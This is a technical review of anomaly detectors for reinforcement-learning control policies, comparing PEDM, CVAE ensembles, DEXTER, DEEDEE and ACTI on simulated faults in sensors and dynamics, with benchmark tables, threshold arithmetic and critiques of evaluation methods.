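1. Run the trained policy in its normal environment for 50 episodes. Use 45 to train the model and hold back 5.
2. Train five networks to predict a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state. Each network starts from different random weights and learns from its own resample of the data.
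3. In deployment, give all five networks the current state and action, and draw 200 possible next states from each. This yields 1,000 samples.
4. Compare every sample with the state that actually follows. The anomaly score is the smallest error: score = min over all samples *s′* of (1/*d*) Σᵢ (*s′*ᵢ − *s*ₜ₊₁,ᵢ)², where *d* is the number of readings.
5. Raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold calculated from the held-back episodes.

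The variance within each network's prediction represents randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), and the differences between the networks' predictions represent gaps in the training data (epistemic uncertainty).

Taking the smallest error suits steps with several healthy outcomes. If the lander's legs may either bounce or hold, the samples spread over both outcomes and at least one falls close to what happens. An average would also include the errors of all the samples near the outcome that did not occur. In the tests by Haider and colleagues, the minimum consistently beat the mean, median and maximum.

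With enough samples, one would land near almost any outcome, including a faulty one. The highest of 1,000 Gaussian samples of a single reading is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the weakened engine's shift of three standard deviations could score close to zero. Using more readings reduces the problem, since a single sample has to match all of them at once. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could occur in theory but did not encounter it with 200 samples per network.

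The tests of PEDM used four simulated tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), HalfCheetah (a running robot), and the robot arms Pusher and Reacher. The faults changed body mass, scaled the agent's actions, added a constant offset or random noise to the actions, or pushed on one body part. For severe faults, PEDM's AUROC was 0.96 on Cartpole, 0.93 on HalfCheetah, 0.85 on Pusher and 0.90 on Reacher.

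Cartpole is the closest example to the weakened engine. Severe faults lowered the policy's reward by only 2%, because the policy corrected for them and kept the pole in familiar positions. A Gaussian model of the states had an AUROC of 0.39. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest recorded case, improved from an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.65 when it compared whole transitions instead of states.

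PEDM scored near chance on all four tasks, at 0.47 to 0.58, when the faults were minor and changed a parameter by about 1%. Haider and colleagues consider this tolerable because these faults reduced the policy's reward by no more than 1%. That argument holds if the operator cares only about reward, but an operator would also want to know that an engine has begun to wear out, even though the wear may not affect reward for weeks.

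They also ran PEDM on the four sensor faults from Danesh and Fern. It beat the recurrent detector's published results on three of seven tasks and did worse on four. It was weak at detecting slow drift, with an AUROC of 0.57 on Cartpole and 0.74 on the lander. A one-step model is poorly suited to detecting drift because the input and the outcome have shifted by nearly the same amount.

Most of these tests use small control tasks. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tried a detector of the same general type in the realistic driving simulator CARLA. They report that it responds to subtle changes in dynamics with few false positives, but they call the evaluation preliminary.

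### Why disagreement is not enough

Another score is how much the transition models in an ensemble differ in their predictions. This resembles the variance of value estimates that Sedlmeier and colleagues used. The score is a poor test for a changed environment because it doesn't use the actual next state.

In the case of the weakened engine, the lander is in a familiar state and the policy gives a familiar command. All five networks have seen many such steps, and they agree that the speed will change by 0.10. It changes by 0.07, but the disagreement remains low because nobody has compared the prediction with the outcome. Disagreement rises only if the fault later carries the craft into unfamiliar states. Haider and colleagues compared several scores calculated from the same networks, with these AUROCs for severe faults:

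| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error among the samples | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of the actual next state | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On Cartpole and Reacher, the variance did no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states, so their agreement there is misleading.

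On Cartpole, which has 5 readings, likelihood works almost as well as the smallest error, but it does worse on HalfCheetah, which has 23. A likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the readings, so small prediction errors in many of them can make a normal step look very unlikely. PEDM has since become a standard baseline, and Mittag and colleagues included it in a test of fifteen detectors. Their own detector, ACTI, also models transitions in reverse.

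### Where to put the threshold

Haider and colleagues tried two thresholds for PEDM: the highest score in the held-back episodes and the average score. They compared them by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). On Cartpole, the highest score gave an F1 of 0.92 and the average gave 0.62. On HalfCheetah, the average did better, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.60 for the highest score.

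The likely cause is the amount of data. Five held-back episodes contain 5,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Cartpole. The highest score tends to rise as more scores are collected, so a longer recording makes the detector less sensitive even when the model and the fault stay the same. A fixed percentile of the scores doesn't keep rising like this. Conformal methods, which Zhang and colleagues also use, set their thresholds from the ranks of scores.

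### A guarantee and its assumptions

Prashant and colleagues combine a conformal threshold with a different kind of transition model, the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). In a variational autoencoder, the encoder turns its input into a Gaussian distribution over possible codes instead of a single compressed code. "Conditional" means that the networks also receive a label, here the previous state. The detector compresses and reconstructs the new state given the previous one, and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

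The action isn't an input because the detector learns from one fixed policy, whose choice of action depends on the previous state. Unlike PEDM's model, the encoder receives the state being checked. A flexible CVAE could therefore copy enough information about an abnormal state into its code to rebuild it accurately, which is the usual weakness of autoencoders.

The detector uses five CVAEs. To set the threshold, it runs them on *M* normal transitions and sorts the 5*M* reconstruction errors from smallest to largest. The user picks a number *δ* between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the error at position *δ* × 5*M* in the sorted list. A new transition raises an alarm only if all five CVAEs produce errors at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate, or recall, of 1 − *δ*.

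With *M* = 1,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the threshold is the 250th smallest of 5,000 errors, so about 95% of normal errors are above it. The calibration includes no anomalies, so concluding that 95% of anomalous errors are also above the threshold requires assuming that anomalies tend to produce errors at least as large as normal transitions do. That is plausible for a broken engine but not for every fault, because an actuator that freezes can make the craft's movement more regular and easier to reconstruct.

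Requiring all five CVAEs to agree weakens the guarantee further, because one small error cancels an alarm. If each CVAE has a 5% chance of producing a small error, independently of the others, all five errors exceed the threshold in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of cases. In the worst case, no two CVAEs produce small errors on the same transition, and the figure falls to 75%. So even with the assumption about anomalous errors, *δ* = 0.05 guarantees a recall of only 75%. Recall reaches 95% only if all five CVAEs always produce their small errors on the same transitions.

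By the same arithmetic, between 75% and 95% of normal transitions would raise an alarm, and this result needs no assumption about anomalies. Prashant and colleagues concede that a high guaranteed recall brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several CVAEs to reduce it. But the guarantee then ensures only that recall is no lower than the false-positive rate, which is also true of a detector that raises an alarm at random on 95% of all steps and so has a recall of 95%.

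An operator could instead place the threshold near the top of the sorted list. This calibration would limit false alarms, as in the conformal version of Zhang and colleagues' detector, if the new transitions are interchangeable with the recorded ones. It would not guarantee a useful level of recall, because no threshold set on normal data alone can do that without an assumption about what anomalies look like.

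The experiments measure something else. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. Half took place in the unchanged training environment. In a quarter, random disturbances altered the agent's actions, and in the remaining quarter the environment had randomly chosen parameters, such as a lander gravity anywhere from almost zero to 12. These are the AUROCs for detecting a changed environment:

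| Detector | Lunar Lander | Ant | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE ensemble | 0.762 | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| PEDM | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.691 |
| DEXTER | 0.657 | 0.671 | 0.697 | 0.706 |

The CVAE ensemble leads in all four, by a wide margin on the lander and a narrow one on Ant, a four-legged robot. For disturbed actions alone, DEXTER, a detector that analyses short stretches of observations, did better on every task except the lander. The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, so these figures don't test the guarantee, which concerns one particular threshold.

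PEDM's 0.691 on Cartpole is also far below the 0.96 that Haider and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may be because the tests use different faults and labels, and because random parameter values will sometimes be close to the normal ones.

Prashant and colleagues also tested states that the agent had rarely met in an unchanged environment, such as very high speeds on the lander. On the lander, the CVAE ensemble scored 0.852 and the uncertainty detector of Sedlmeier and colleagues scored 0.850. On Pendulum, the uncertainty detector scored 0.823 and the CVAE ensemble 0.797. The CVAE ensemble's advantage is therefore that it covers both changed environments and rarely met states. Prashant and colleagues also report that training the CVAEs to rebuild the state two steps later improved accuracy but delayed detection.

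### Adding up evidence over time

A weak fault may never produce a single error large enough to stand out. Suppose the error on a healthy flight averages 1 but occasionally reaches 3, and a fault raises the average to 2.5. A threshold above 3 misses the fault, and a threshold of 2 raises false alarms. But six errors of 2.5 in a row are very unlikely on a healthy flight.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard statistical method for collecting such evidence. At each step it adds the amount by which the error *x*ₜ exceeds its normal mean *μ* plus an allowance *k*, called the slack:

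*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

The maximum prevents the sum from dropping below zero, so a long healthy period does not build up credit that would hide a later fault. With a mean of 1, a slack of 0.5 and an alarm level of 4, the sum develops like this:

| Step | Error | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | +1 | 2 |
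| 5 | 2.5 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | +1 | 4, alarm |

The alarm goes off on the fourth step of the fault. A single error of 5 on a healthy flight would raise the sum to 3.5, just below the alarm level, and seven ordinary steps would bring it back to zero.

Larger faults are detected sooner, because the delay is roughly the alarm level divided by the amount added at each step. A fault that raises the average error to 1.6 takes about 40 steps to detect. If the average rises to 1.5 or less, the sum has no upward trend, and only chance fluctuations can trigger an alarm. Lowering the slack or the alarm level catches weaker faults sooner but also raises more false alarms. Danesh and Fern also used CUSUM for their alarms, so adding up evidence does not by itself reduce false alarms to a practical level.

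### When the errors stay the same size

CUSUM can add up only the evidence that the scores contain. Nasvytis and colleagues designed tests in which a one-step prediction error contains almost none. Their agents and detectors learn in an environment with random noise that is independent from one step to the next. At a random moment, the noise becomes correlated:

*Y*ₜ = *φY*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Here *Y*ₜ is the noise at step *t*, *ε*ₜ is a fresh random draw, and *φ* sets how much of the old noise carries over. The paper's examples use a *φ* of 0.95, so half of a disturbance remains after 13 or 14 steps. A smudge on a camera lens has this effect because it shifts a whole series of readings in the same direction.

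The simplest test contains only noise, which changes from independent to correlated. While the noise is independent, the previous reading doesn't help predict the next one, so the best prediction is always the average. When the noise becomes correlated, its overall size stays the same, so readings still differ from the average by just as much. The distribution of prediction errors is therefore the same before and after the change, and a detector that looks at errors one at a time can do no better than chance. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51. Adding CUSUM to PEDM didn't help, and the average detection time was 200 steps, the full length of an episode.

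The other tests add correlated noise to the agent's observations or to the environment's state. PEDM averaged 0.59 with observation noise and 0.57 with state noise. The main exception was observation noise on Reacher, where PEDM reached 0.81 to 0.87 when the noise was correlated between consecutive steps.

### DEXTER

To detect such changes, a detector has to examine several consecutive observations together. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, takes the last ten observations and treats the values of each reading across them as a separate time series. It uses the software library tsfresh to calculate hundreds of statistics for each series, including the median, the number of peaks, the strength of regular oscillations, and the correlation between each value and earlier ones. The aim is to include enough statistics that any kind of anomaly affects some of them.

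An isolation forest then scores the statistics. Each of its many random trees repeatedly splits the normal data in two by picking a statistic and a random cut-off. An unusual case takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than a typical one, which has many similar cases around it, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. DEXTER has one forest per reading, eight for the lander, and averages their scores.

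If a fault affects only one of eight sensors, DEXTER's averaging divides its contribution by eight. DEXTER also cannot detect abnormal combinations of readings that are each normal on their own. For example, Mahalanobis distance easily flags a lander that is high and descending slowly, but DEXTER's separate forests for height and speed each score it as normal. Nasvytis and colleagues leave relations between readings to future work.

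DEXTER+C adds a CUSUM rule that sums the differences between DEXTER's score and its normal average, without any slack. The alarm level is set so that the highest sum exceeds it in only 1% of held-out normal episodes. However, the published pseudocode resets negative sums to zero during deployment but not during this calibration. For scores that differ from the average by −3, +2 and +2, the sum peaks at 1 without the reset and at 4 with it. If the software matches the pseudocode, more than 1% of normal episodes could raise an alarm. Without slack, the sum also drifts up and down, so an alarm level calibrated on short episodes would produce more false alarms in longer ones.

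DEXTER did far better than PEDM on correlated noise. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89 on the noise alone, where DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations and 11 of 12 with a noisy state, but it was sometimes close to chance. On Reacher with a noisy state and step-to-step correlation, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, and DEXTER+C took 194 to 199 steps to raise an alarm.

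The order reverses for severe faults of the kind Haider and colleagues introduced. On Cartpole, PEDM had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.0 and, with CUSUM added, raised alarms within about three steps on average. DEXTER had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.71, and DEXTER+C took 50 steps or more. On Reacher, PEDM ranked the anomalous steps almost perfectly for four of five severe faults, with AUROCs of 0.95 or higher, but its CUSUM version rarely raised an alarm in time for those four, taking 53 to 201 steps on average.

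Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that DEXTER is better for minor faults and PEDM for severe ones, and they suggest combining the two. The figures for minor faults may be misleading, however. On Cartpole, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 for faults of around 1% but lower for the severe version of every fault, although a detector that responds to faults should score higher on severe ones. Haider and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.23 for a plain isolation forest on minor Cartpole faults, because it rated the first moments of an episode, when the pole is still swinging into position, as more anomalous than anything after the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues report no AUROC below 0.5 in their tables. If they replaced any lower value with one minus that value, a result of 0.23 would appear as 0.77, and DEXTER's results on minor faults could reflect the difference between early and late steps more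 than the faults themselves.

### DEEDEE

DEXTER's hundreds of statistics take time to compute. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, count 794 per reading and replace them with two. Their detector keeps the ten-step window, the isolation forests and the averaging. One statistic is the mean of the window. (The paper's abstract calls it an episode-wise mean, but the method calculates it over ten steps.) The other measures how similar the latest value *x*₁₀ is to the nine before it:

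similarity = *s* × exp(−*d* / *σ*²), where *d* = Σᵢ (*x*₁₀ − *x*ᵢ)²

The constants *s* and *σ* control the scale and the sensitivity. The similarity is high when the latest value is close to the earlier ones and falls towards zero as they move apart.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics with no explicit measure of correlation should detect correlated noise. A short calculation suggests that both depend on correlation indirectly. The expected value of *d* is 18 for independent noise with a variance of 1, but about 4 for correlated noise of the same size with *φ* = 0.95, because neighbouring values lie close together. The variance of the window mean is 0.10 for independent noise and about 0.85 for correlated noise, because only independent noise largely cancels out over ten steps.

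Aljaafari and colleagues claim that DEEDEE reduces compute roughly 600-fold and improves accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. The compute saving matches their training times for 45 short episodes on Pusher, which were about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The saving is closer to 110-fold compared with PEDM. These training times don't show how much faster DEEDEE scores a new observation at run time.

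The 5 points of "accuracy" are DEEDEE's average lead over DEXTER in AUROC across twelve tests with noisy observations. DEEDEE scored higher in six of them, equalled DEXTER in one and scored lower in five. In twelve tests with a noisy state, it led by about 9 points on average. Using only one of the two statistics usually gave worse results.

That advantage does not extend to severe faults in the dynamics. On Reacher, DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72, whereas PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 for every severe fault except changed body mass. On Pusher, DEEDEE did better than PEDM in nine of ten tests, but in most cases its AUROC was about 0.84 for both minor and severe faults. A fault of 1% should be much harder to detect than a severe one, so these figures are open to the same doubt as DEXTER's. DEEDEE also needs a separate set of episodes for tuning *σ*.

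### Normal transitions in an abnormal flight

Even a perfect transition model misses some anomalies. Mittag and colleagues point out that transition models cannot detect when an agent is in unfamiliar territory if each individual transition remains predictable. For example, a gust might carry the lander far outside the region it normally flies through, while its engines and gravity continue to behave as usual.

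A changed objective can be just as hard to detect. If somebody loads the policy that saves fuel and ignores the pad, every engine burst still has its normal effect. PEDM takes the action as given and checks only the outcome, so it should not raise an alarm as long as the craft stays in states where PEDM's networks predict well. The CVAE detector predicts the next state from the previous state alone, so its predictions depend on how the original policy acts. A policy that acts differently leads to different next states, which could trigger an alarm, but the operator could not tell from the alarm whether the engine had failed or the policy had a different objective.

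## How reliable are these detectors in controlled tests?

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose the faults, labels and competing detectors for their own tests, so figures from separate papers are hard to compare. For example, PEDM's AUROC on Cartpole was 0.96 in one paper and 0.69 in another. Mittag and colleagues built *OOD-RL-Bench* to score many detectors on the same recordings, and later used it for a second, larger comparison that includes their own detector.

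### Nine faults on one lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* used a single frozen policy for every flight. It trained eight detectors on 30 undisturbed flights, then tested them on 20 more flights for each fault. These test flights lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began a third of the way through.

Three detectors, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and an autoencoder, score single observations. PEDM and ensemble disagreement use transition models. CUSUM adds up deviations over time, and a time-series detector calculates averages, spreads and similar statistics over a recent window. The last detector, Lyapunov divergence, finds the stretch of flight in the normal record that is most similar to the current one and measures how fast the two move apart.

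These are the results of the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault:

| Fault | How applied | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on readings | Edited recording | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Edited recording | Time-series | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Edited recording | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
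| Readings shifted and spread out | Edited recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Edited recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck engine | Live flight | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movement scaled up | Live flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine fires | Live flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Scaling that grows over 200 steps | Live flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

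The first four faults are nearly solved, and all four are edits to a finished recording. The AUROC alone makes results for the other five look much better than they are. The stuck engine has an AUROC of 0.919, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of its anomalous steps would also flag half of the normal ones.

The kernel density detector did best on the stuck engine even though it does not use actions as input. The fault soon pushes the craft into unusual positions, which the detector picks up. An operator therefore could not tell from its alarm that an engine had failed.

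PEDM had the highest AUROC on the dynamics faults, but its alarms came very late because its threshold was high. It never raised an alarm for the fault that changes movement only when the main engine fires. For the fault that scales all movement, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899) but raised its first alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

All of these figures also depend on the size of the fault. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM on scaled movement with faults of different sizes. The 0.927 in the table matches their result for a setting of 0.8, at which the craft moves 2.2 times as far in each step as it should. At a setting of 0.1, at which the craft moves 15% too far, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608, and it had to flag 70% of the normal steps to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

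### Removing drift within an episode

Many earlier tests, including those of Nasvytis et al. and Aljaafari et al., label the steps before a fault as normal and the steps after it in the same episode as anomalous. The anomalous steps then always come later, so a detector that scores each step only by its step number gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0, even if the fault did nothing. Starting the fault at a random moment, as Nasvytis et al. did, does not solve this, because the anomalous steps still come last.

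Matched-time evaluation removes the advantage in three steps:

1. Run the policy twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without.
2. Discard the steps before the fault begins, in both runs.
3. Calculate the AUROC by comparing the remaining faulty scores with the clean scores from the same timesteps.

The step-number detector now produces identical scores in both runs, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

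The Lyapunov detector was nearly as uninformative. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared early steps with late ones, and 0.539 when they matched the times. To confirm the cause, they labelled the last two-thirds of each undisturbed flight as anomalous, and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.812. Matching the times lowered PEDM's AUROC less, from 0.935 to 0.874. Kernel density scores drift in the opposite direction, with an AUROC of 0.376 on the undisturbed flights, so comparing early steps with late ones would make that detector look worse than it is.

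When a fault acts during a live flight, the faulty run soon diverges from the fault-free one. At step 300, the faulty lander may be tumbling while the other sits on the pad. The comparison therefore covers all the fault's effects, including unusual positions the lander reaches much later.

Matched-time evaluation makes the test fairer, but a real flight has no undisturbed copy to compare against, so a drifting score can still cause false alarms towards the end of a healthy flight.

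### Six environments and fifteen detectors

The second study, on transition irreversibility, addresses the most obvious weakness of the first, which relied on one policy in one environment. Mittag and colleagues used six simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, Acrobot, three walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), and a simplified version of the video game Breakout, in which the agent sees small images. They trained ten policies for each task from different random seeds and kept all of them regardless of performance.

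Each policy ran for 90 undisturbed episodes. Thirty trained the detectors, 20 supplied the normal profile for each timestep, 20 set the thresholds and 20 served as matched twins. The confidence intervals treat each policy as one observation, because the thousands of steps from one policy reflect the same behavior and the same fitted detectors. Counting the steps separately would make the results look more certain than they are.

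They also fixed the severity of every fault before running any detector, so that no one could pick severities that suited a favoured detector. They used a pilot policy to measure how much each fault changed the trajectories, for instance how far the readings moved from those of the undisturbed twin. They then chose five severity levels, with effects of roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest they could produce. They excluded a fault from an environment if its effect shrank as the setting rose, if it had too few distinct levels, or if it made the simulation unstable.

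Thirty-nine of the 54 combinations of fault and environment qualified. Only four faults qualified in all six environments: random noise, readings set to zero, shifted readings, and stuck actuators. The plan had required at least six such faults. Mittag and colleagues lowered the minimum to four after they saw which faults had qualified, but before they tested any detector.

### How ACTI works

Their own detector is called action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI). It starts from the difficulty that a large prediction error can mean a fault or merely a step that is hard to predict, such as a touchdown. ACTI uses two networks. The forward model *q*_f predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The reverse model *q*_r receives the next state and the action and predicts the state that came before. The difference between their log-likelihoods is the contrast:

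*i*ₜ = log *q*_f(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − log *q*_r(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ)

If a touchdown is equally hard to predict in both directions, the subtraction cancels out that difficulty. It can also cancel out a fault. For example, the weakened engine lowers the forward log-likelihood by 4.5. If the reverse model is equally precise, its log-likelihood also drops by 4.5 and the contrast doesn't change. If the reverse model's standard deviation is twice as large, its log-likelihood drops by only 1.1 and the contrast falls by 3.4.

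ACTI next compares the contrast with its normal mean *μ*(*t*) and standard deviation *σ*(*t*) at the same timestep, and averages the result over the last 20 steps:

*z*ₜ = |*i*ₜ − *μ*(*t*)| / *σ*(*t*)

score = average of *z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₋₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁₉

The absolute value is essential because a fault can raise or lower the contrast. On Breakout, the absolute deviation gave an AUROC of 0.922, while the raw contrast gave 0.491 and its negative gave 0.548, both close to chance.

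The idea comes from statistical physics, where the difference between a process and its time reversal is related to entropy production. Mittag and colleagues do not claim that ACTI measures entropy production.

### The ranking

These are the averages for the four shared faults over all six environments and five severity levels:

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Average delay (steps) |
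|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI plus occupancy | 0.957 | 13.0% | 15.9 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Occupancy only | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 |
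| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

"Occupancy" is the Mahalanobis distance of the current state and action together. Mittag and colleagues added it because transition models can miss unfamiliar state-action pairs, but adding it did not improve ACTI.

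ACTI's lead over PEDM is 0.041, with a 95% interval from 0.037 to 0.044. It is largest on Breakout (0.909 against 0.805) and almost disappears on Humanoid (0.988 against 0.981). Their difference in delay is not statistically significant. PEDM's delay is far shorter than the 272 steps it averaged in the first study. The faults and environments differ between the studies, as does the threshold, which is now the 95th percentile of normal scores instead of the maximum.

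The detectors also differ greatly in speed. ACTI takes a median of 0.0017 milliseconds to score a transition, PEDM takes 0.222 milliseconds, and DEXTER takes between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending on the environment. A controller that acts 100 times per second has 10 milliseconds for each step, so DEXTER could not keep up in the environment where it is slowest.

Nasvytis and colleagues concluded that DEXTER is better for minor faults and PEDM for severe ones. In the later matched-time comparison, DEXTER scored 0.780 at the weakest severity level and PEDM scored 0.827, which conflicts with the advice to choose DEXTER for minor faults. However, the two studies use different faults, and only the earlier one included correlated noise.

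### What made the difference

ACTI came first, but its reverse model did not measurably improve it. Mittag and colleagues built a forward-only version, ACTI-Forward, with the same network size, calibration and smoothing. ACTI-Forward's AUROC was 0.002 higher, well within chance. It did significantly better on the area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure of ranking, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. A reverse-only version was also about as good as the full detector. They therefore recommend ACTI-Forward, and suggest that calibrating by timestep may already remove much of the difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel.

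Smoothing helped most. At the middle severity level, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

A calculation shows why averaging has so much effect. Suppose the normal contrast follows a Gaussian distribution and a fault shifts it by one standard deviation. With a threshold that flags 5% of normal steps, a single value of *z* detects the fault on 17% of steps. Once the fault has lasted 20 steps, an average of 20 independent values detects it nearly 80% of the time at the same false-positive rate. Until then, the average still includes values from before the fault, which causes the extra delay.

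Calibration by timestep added 0.009 to the AUROC at the same severity level and shortened the delay by 16 steps. It requires every episode to follow roughly the same schedule, so that step 300 of one run resembles step 300 of another. These simulations meet that requirement because they all start from the beginning and run for a fixed time, but the work of a warehouse robot that runs all day would not.

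Adding the action to the models improved the score by 0.010 and shortened the delay by about six steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute this small gain to their policies, which nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. In a pilot with one policy and no matched times, the gain appeared to be 0.09.

These ablations suggest that ACTI's lead over PEDM may come from smoothing and calibration, neither of which was applied to PEDM's scores. The plain forward-error detector and ACTI-Forward each rely on a single forward network, and their AUROCs differ by about 0.05, roughly what smoothing and calibration contribute together. With both added, PEDM might match ACTI, though it would still be much slower.

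### Hard cases

The average of 0.958 combines easy and difficult faults. At the lowest severity level, ACTI's AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. At the highest levels, the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02, so the choice of detector matters mainly for mild faults.

Fifteen further combinations qualified in some environments but not all, and Mittag and colleagues report them separately. Delayed readings were hard to detect wherever they could be tested, because a reading from five steps ago is normal except for its timing. ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 on both the lander and Breakout. On the lander, the version without actions had an AUROC of only 0.517, because the log pairs old readings with current commands and a detector that ignores the commands cannot detect the mismatch. PEDM did best on the lander, at 0.733, but fell to 0.540 on Breakout, where DEXTER+C led with 0.720.

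Another fault weakens the craft's or robot's movement only when the policy issues a particular command. Mittag and colleagues designed it to test directly whether knowing the action helps detection, but the evidence is mixed. On Acrobot, no detector scored above 0.65. On Breakout, ACTI scored 0.894, the version without actions 0.897, and PEDM, which also uses the action, 0.600.

Even a simple change in dynamics can be hard to detect. When all of the lander's movement was scaled, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.805 and PEDM 0.790. When the change grew gradually, both fell to between 0.72 and 0.73. In the first study, PEDM scored 0.927 and 0.869 on these faults, with one policy and one severity for each.

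Mittag and colleagues also repeated the check on undisturbed runs, which contained no anomalies. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, still appeared to find some when the test compared early steps with late ones. DEXTER did not, which is some evidence against the suspicion that drift explains its earlier results, although that suspicion concerned Cartpole, which is not one of the six environments.

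### From scores to alarms

With the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, fourteen of the detectors flagged between 4.7% and 5.1% of the steps in new undisturbed runs, so the calibration worked as intended. That is about 25 flagged steps in an undisturbed 500-step flight.

How many healthy flights those steps would interrupt depends on how they are distributed. If each step had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, almost every flight would be interrupted, because the chance of a 500-step flight without an alarm would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. The same rate per step could also come from one flight in 20 raising an alarm on every step, with no interruptions to the other 19.

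Actual alarms fall between these extremes because neighbouring steps are not independent. A lander's position and speed barely change from one step to the next, and a flight that starts with an unusually hard push may look odd for some time. Smoothing adds to this dependence. Two consecutive ACTI scores share 19 of their 20 values, so their correlation is 0.95 even if the values are unrelated.

If false alarms come in bursts of 20 steps, 25 flagged steps per flight amount to 1.25 bursts on average. If the bursts occur at random, about 71% of healthy flights contain at least one. To interrupt only 5% of healthy flights, the operator would have to lower the false-alarm rate from 5% of steps to about 0.2%. In twenty calibration flights, 0.2% of the 10,000 steps is 20 steps, which might all belong to a single burst in one flight. Setting such a threshold reliably would take far more recordings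 than Mittag and colleagues used.

ACTI's average delay of 11.1 steps is stronger evidence that it detects the fault if false alarms come in bursts. With bursts of 20 steps, a false alarm would occur within 11 steps of a given moment only about 8% of the time, so most of ACTI's early alarms must be responses to the fault. If false alarms were independent, one would occur after about 20 steps on average, which makes a delay of 11.1 steps less impressive.

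DEXTER+C sets its threshold using whole episodes, which raises its average detection delay to 132 steps, compared with 46 for DEXTER. It still flagged 4.2% of normal steps, so at least 4.2% of normal episodes had an alarm. The share was probably higher, because a running sum takes time to reach its threshold and the early steps of an episode with an alarm therefore go unflagged.

An operator who wants to catch 95% of anomalous steps would have to accept more false alarms. At that recall, ACTI has a false-positive rate of 12.8%, so it flags 64 of every 500 normal steps. If one step in a hundred is anomalous, only about 7% of the steps ACTI flags are anomalous, compared with about 4% for PEDM.

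### Replication and gaps

PEDM has the best independent support. Nasvytis and colleagues tested it on the same five types of severe fault as its inventors did. Their AUROCs average 0.96 on Cartpole and 0.89 on Reacher, compared with 0.96 and 0.90 in the original tests. The results are therefore reproducible, but drift could still have affected them because these tests did not use matched times.

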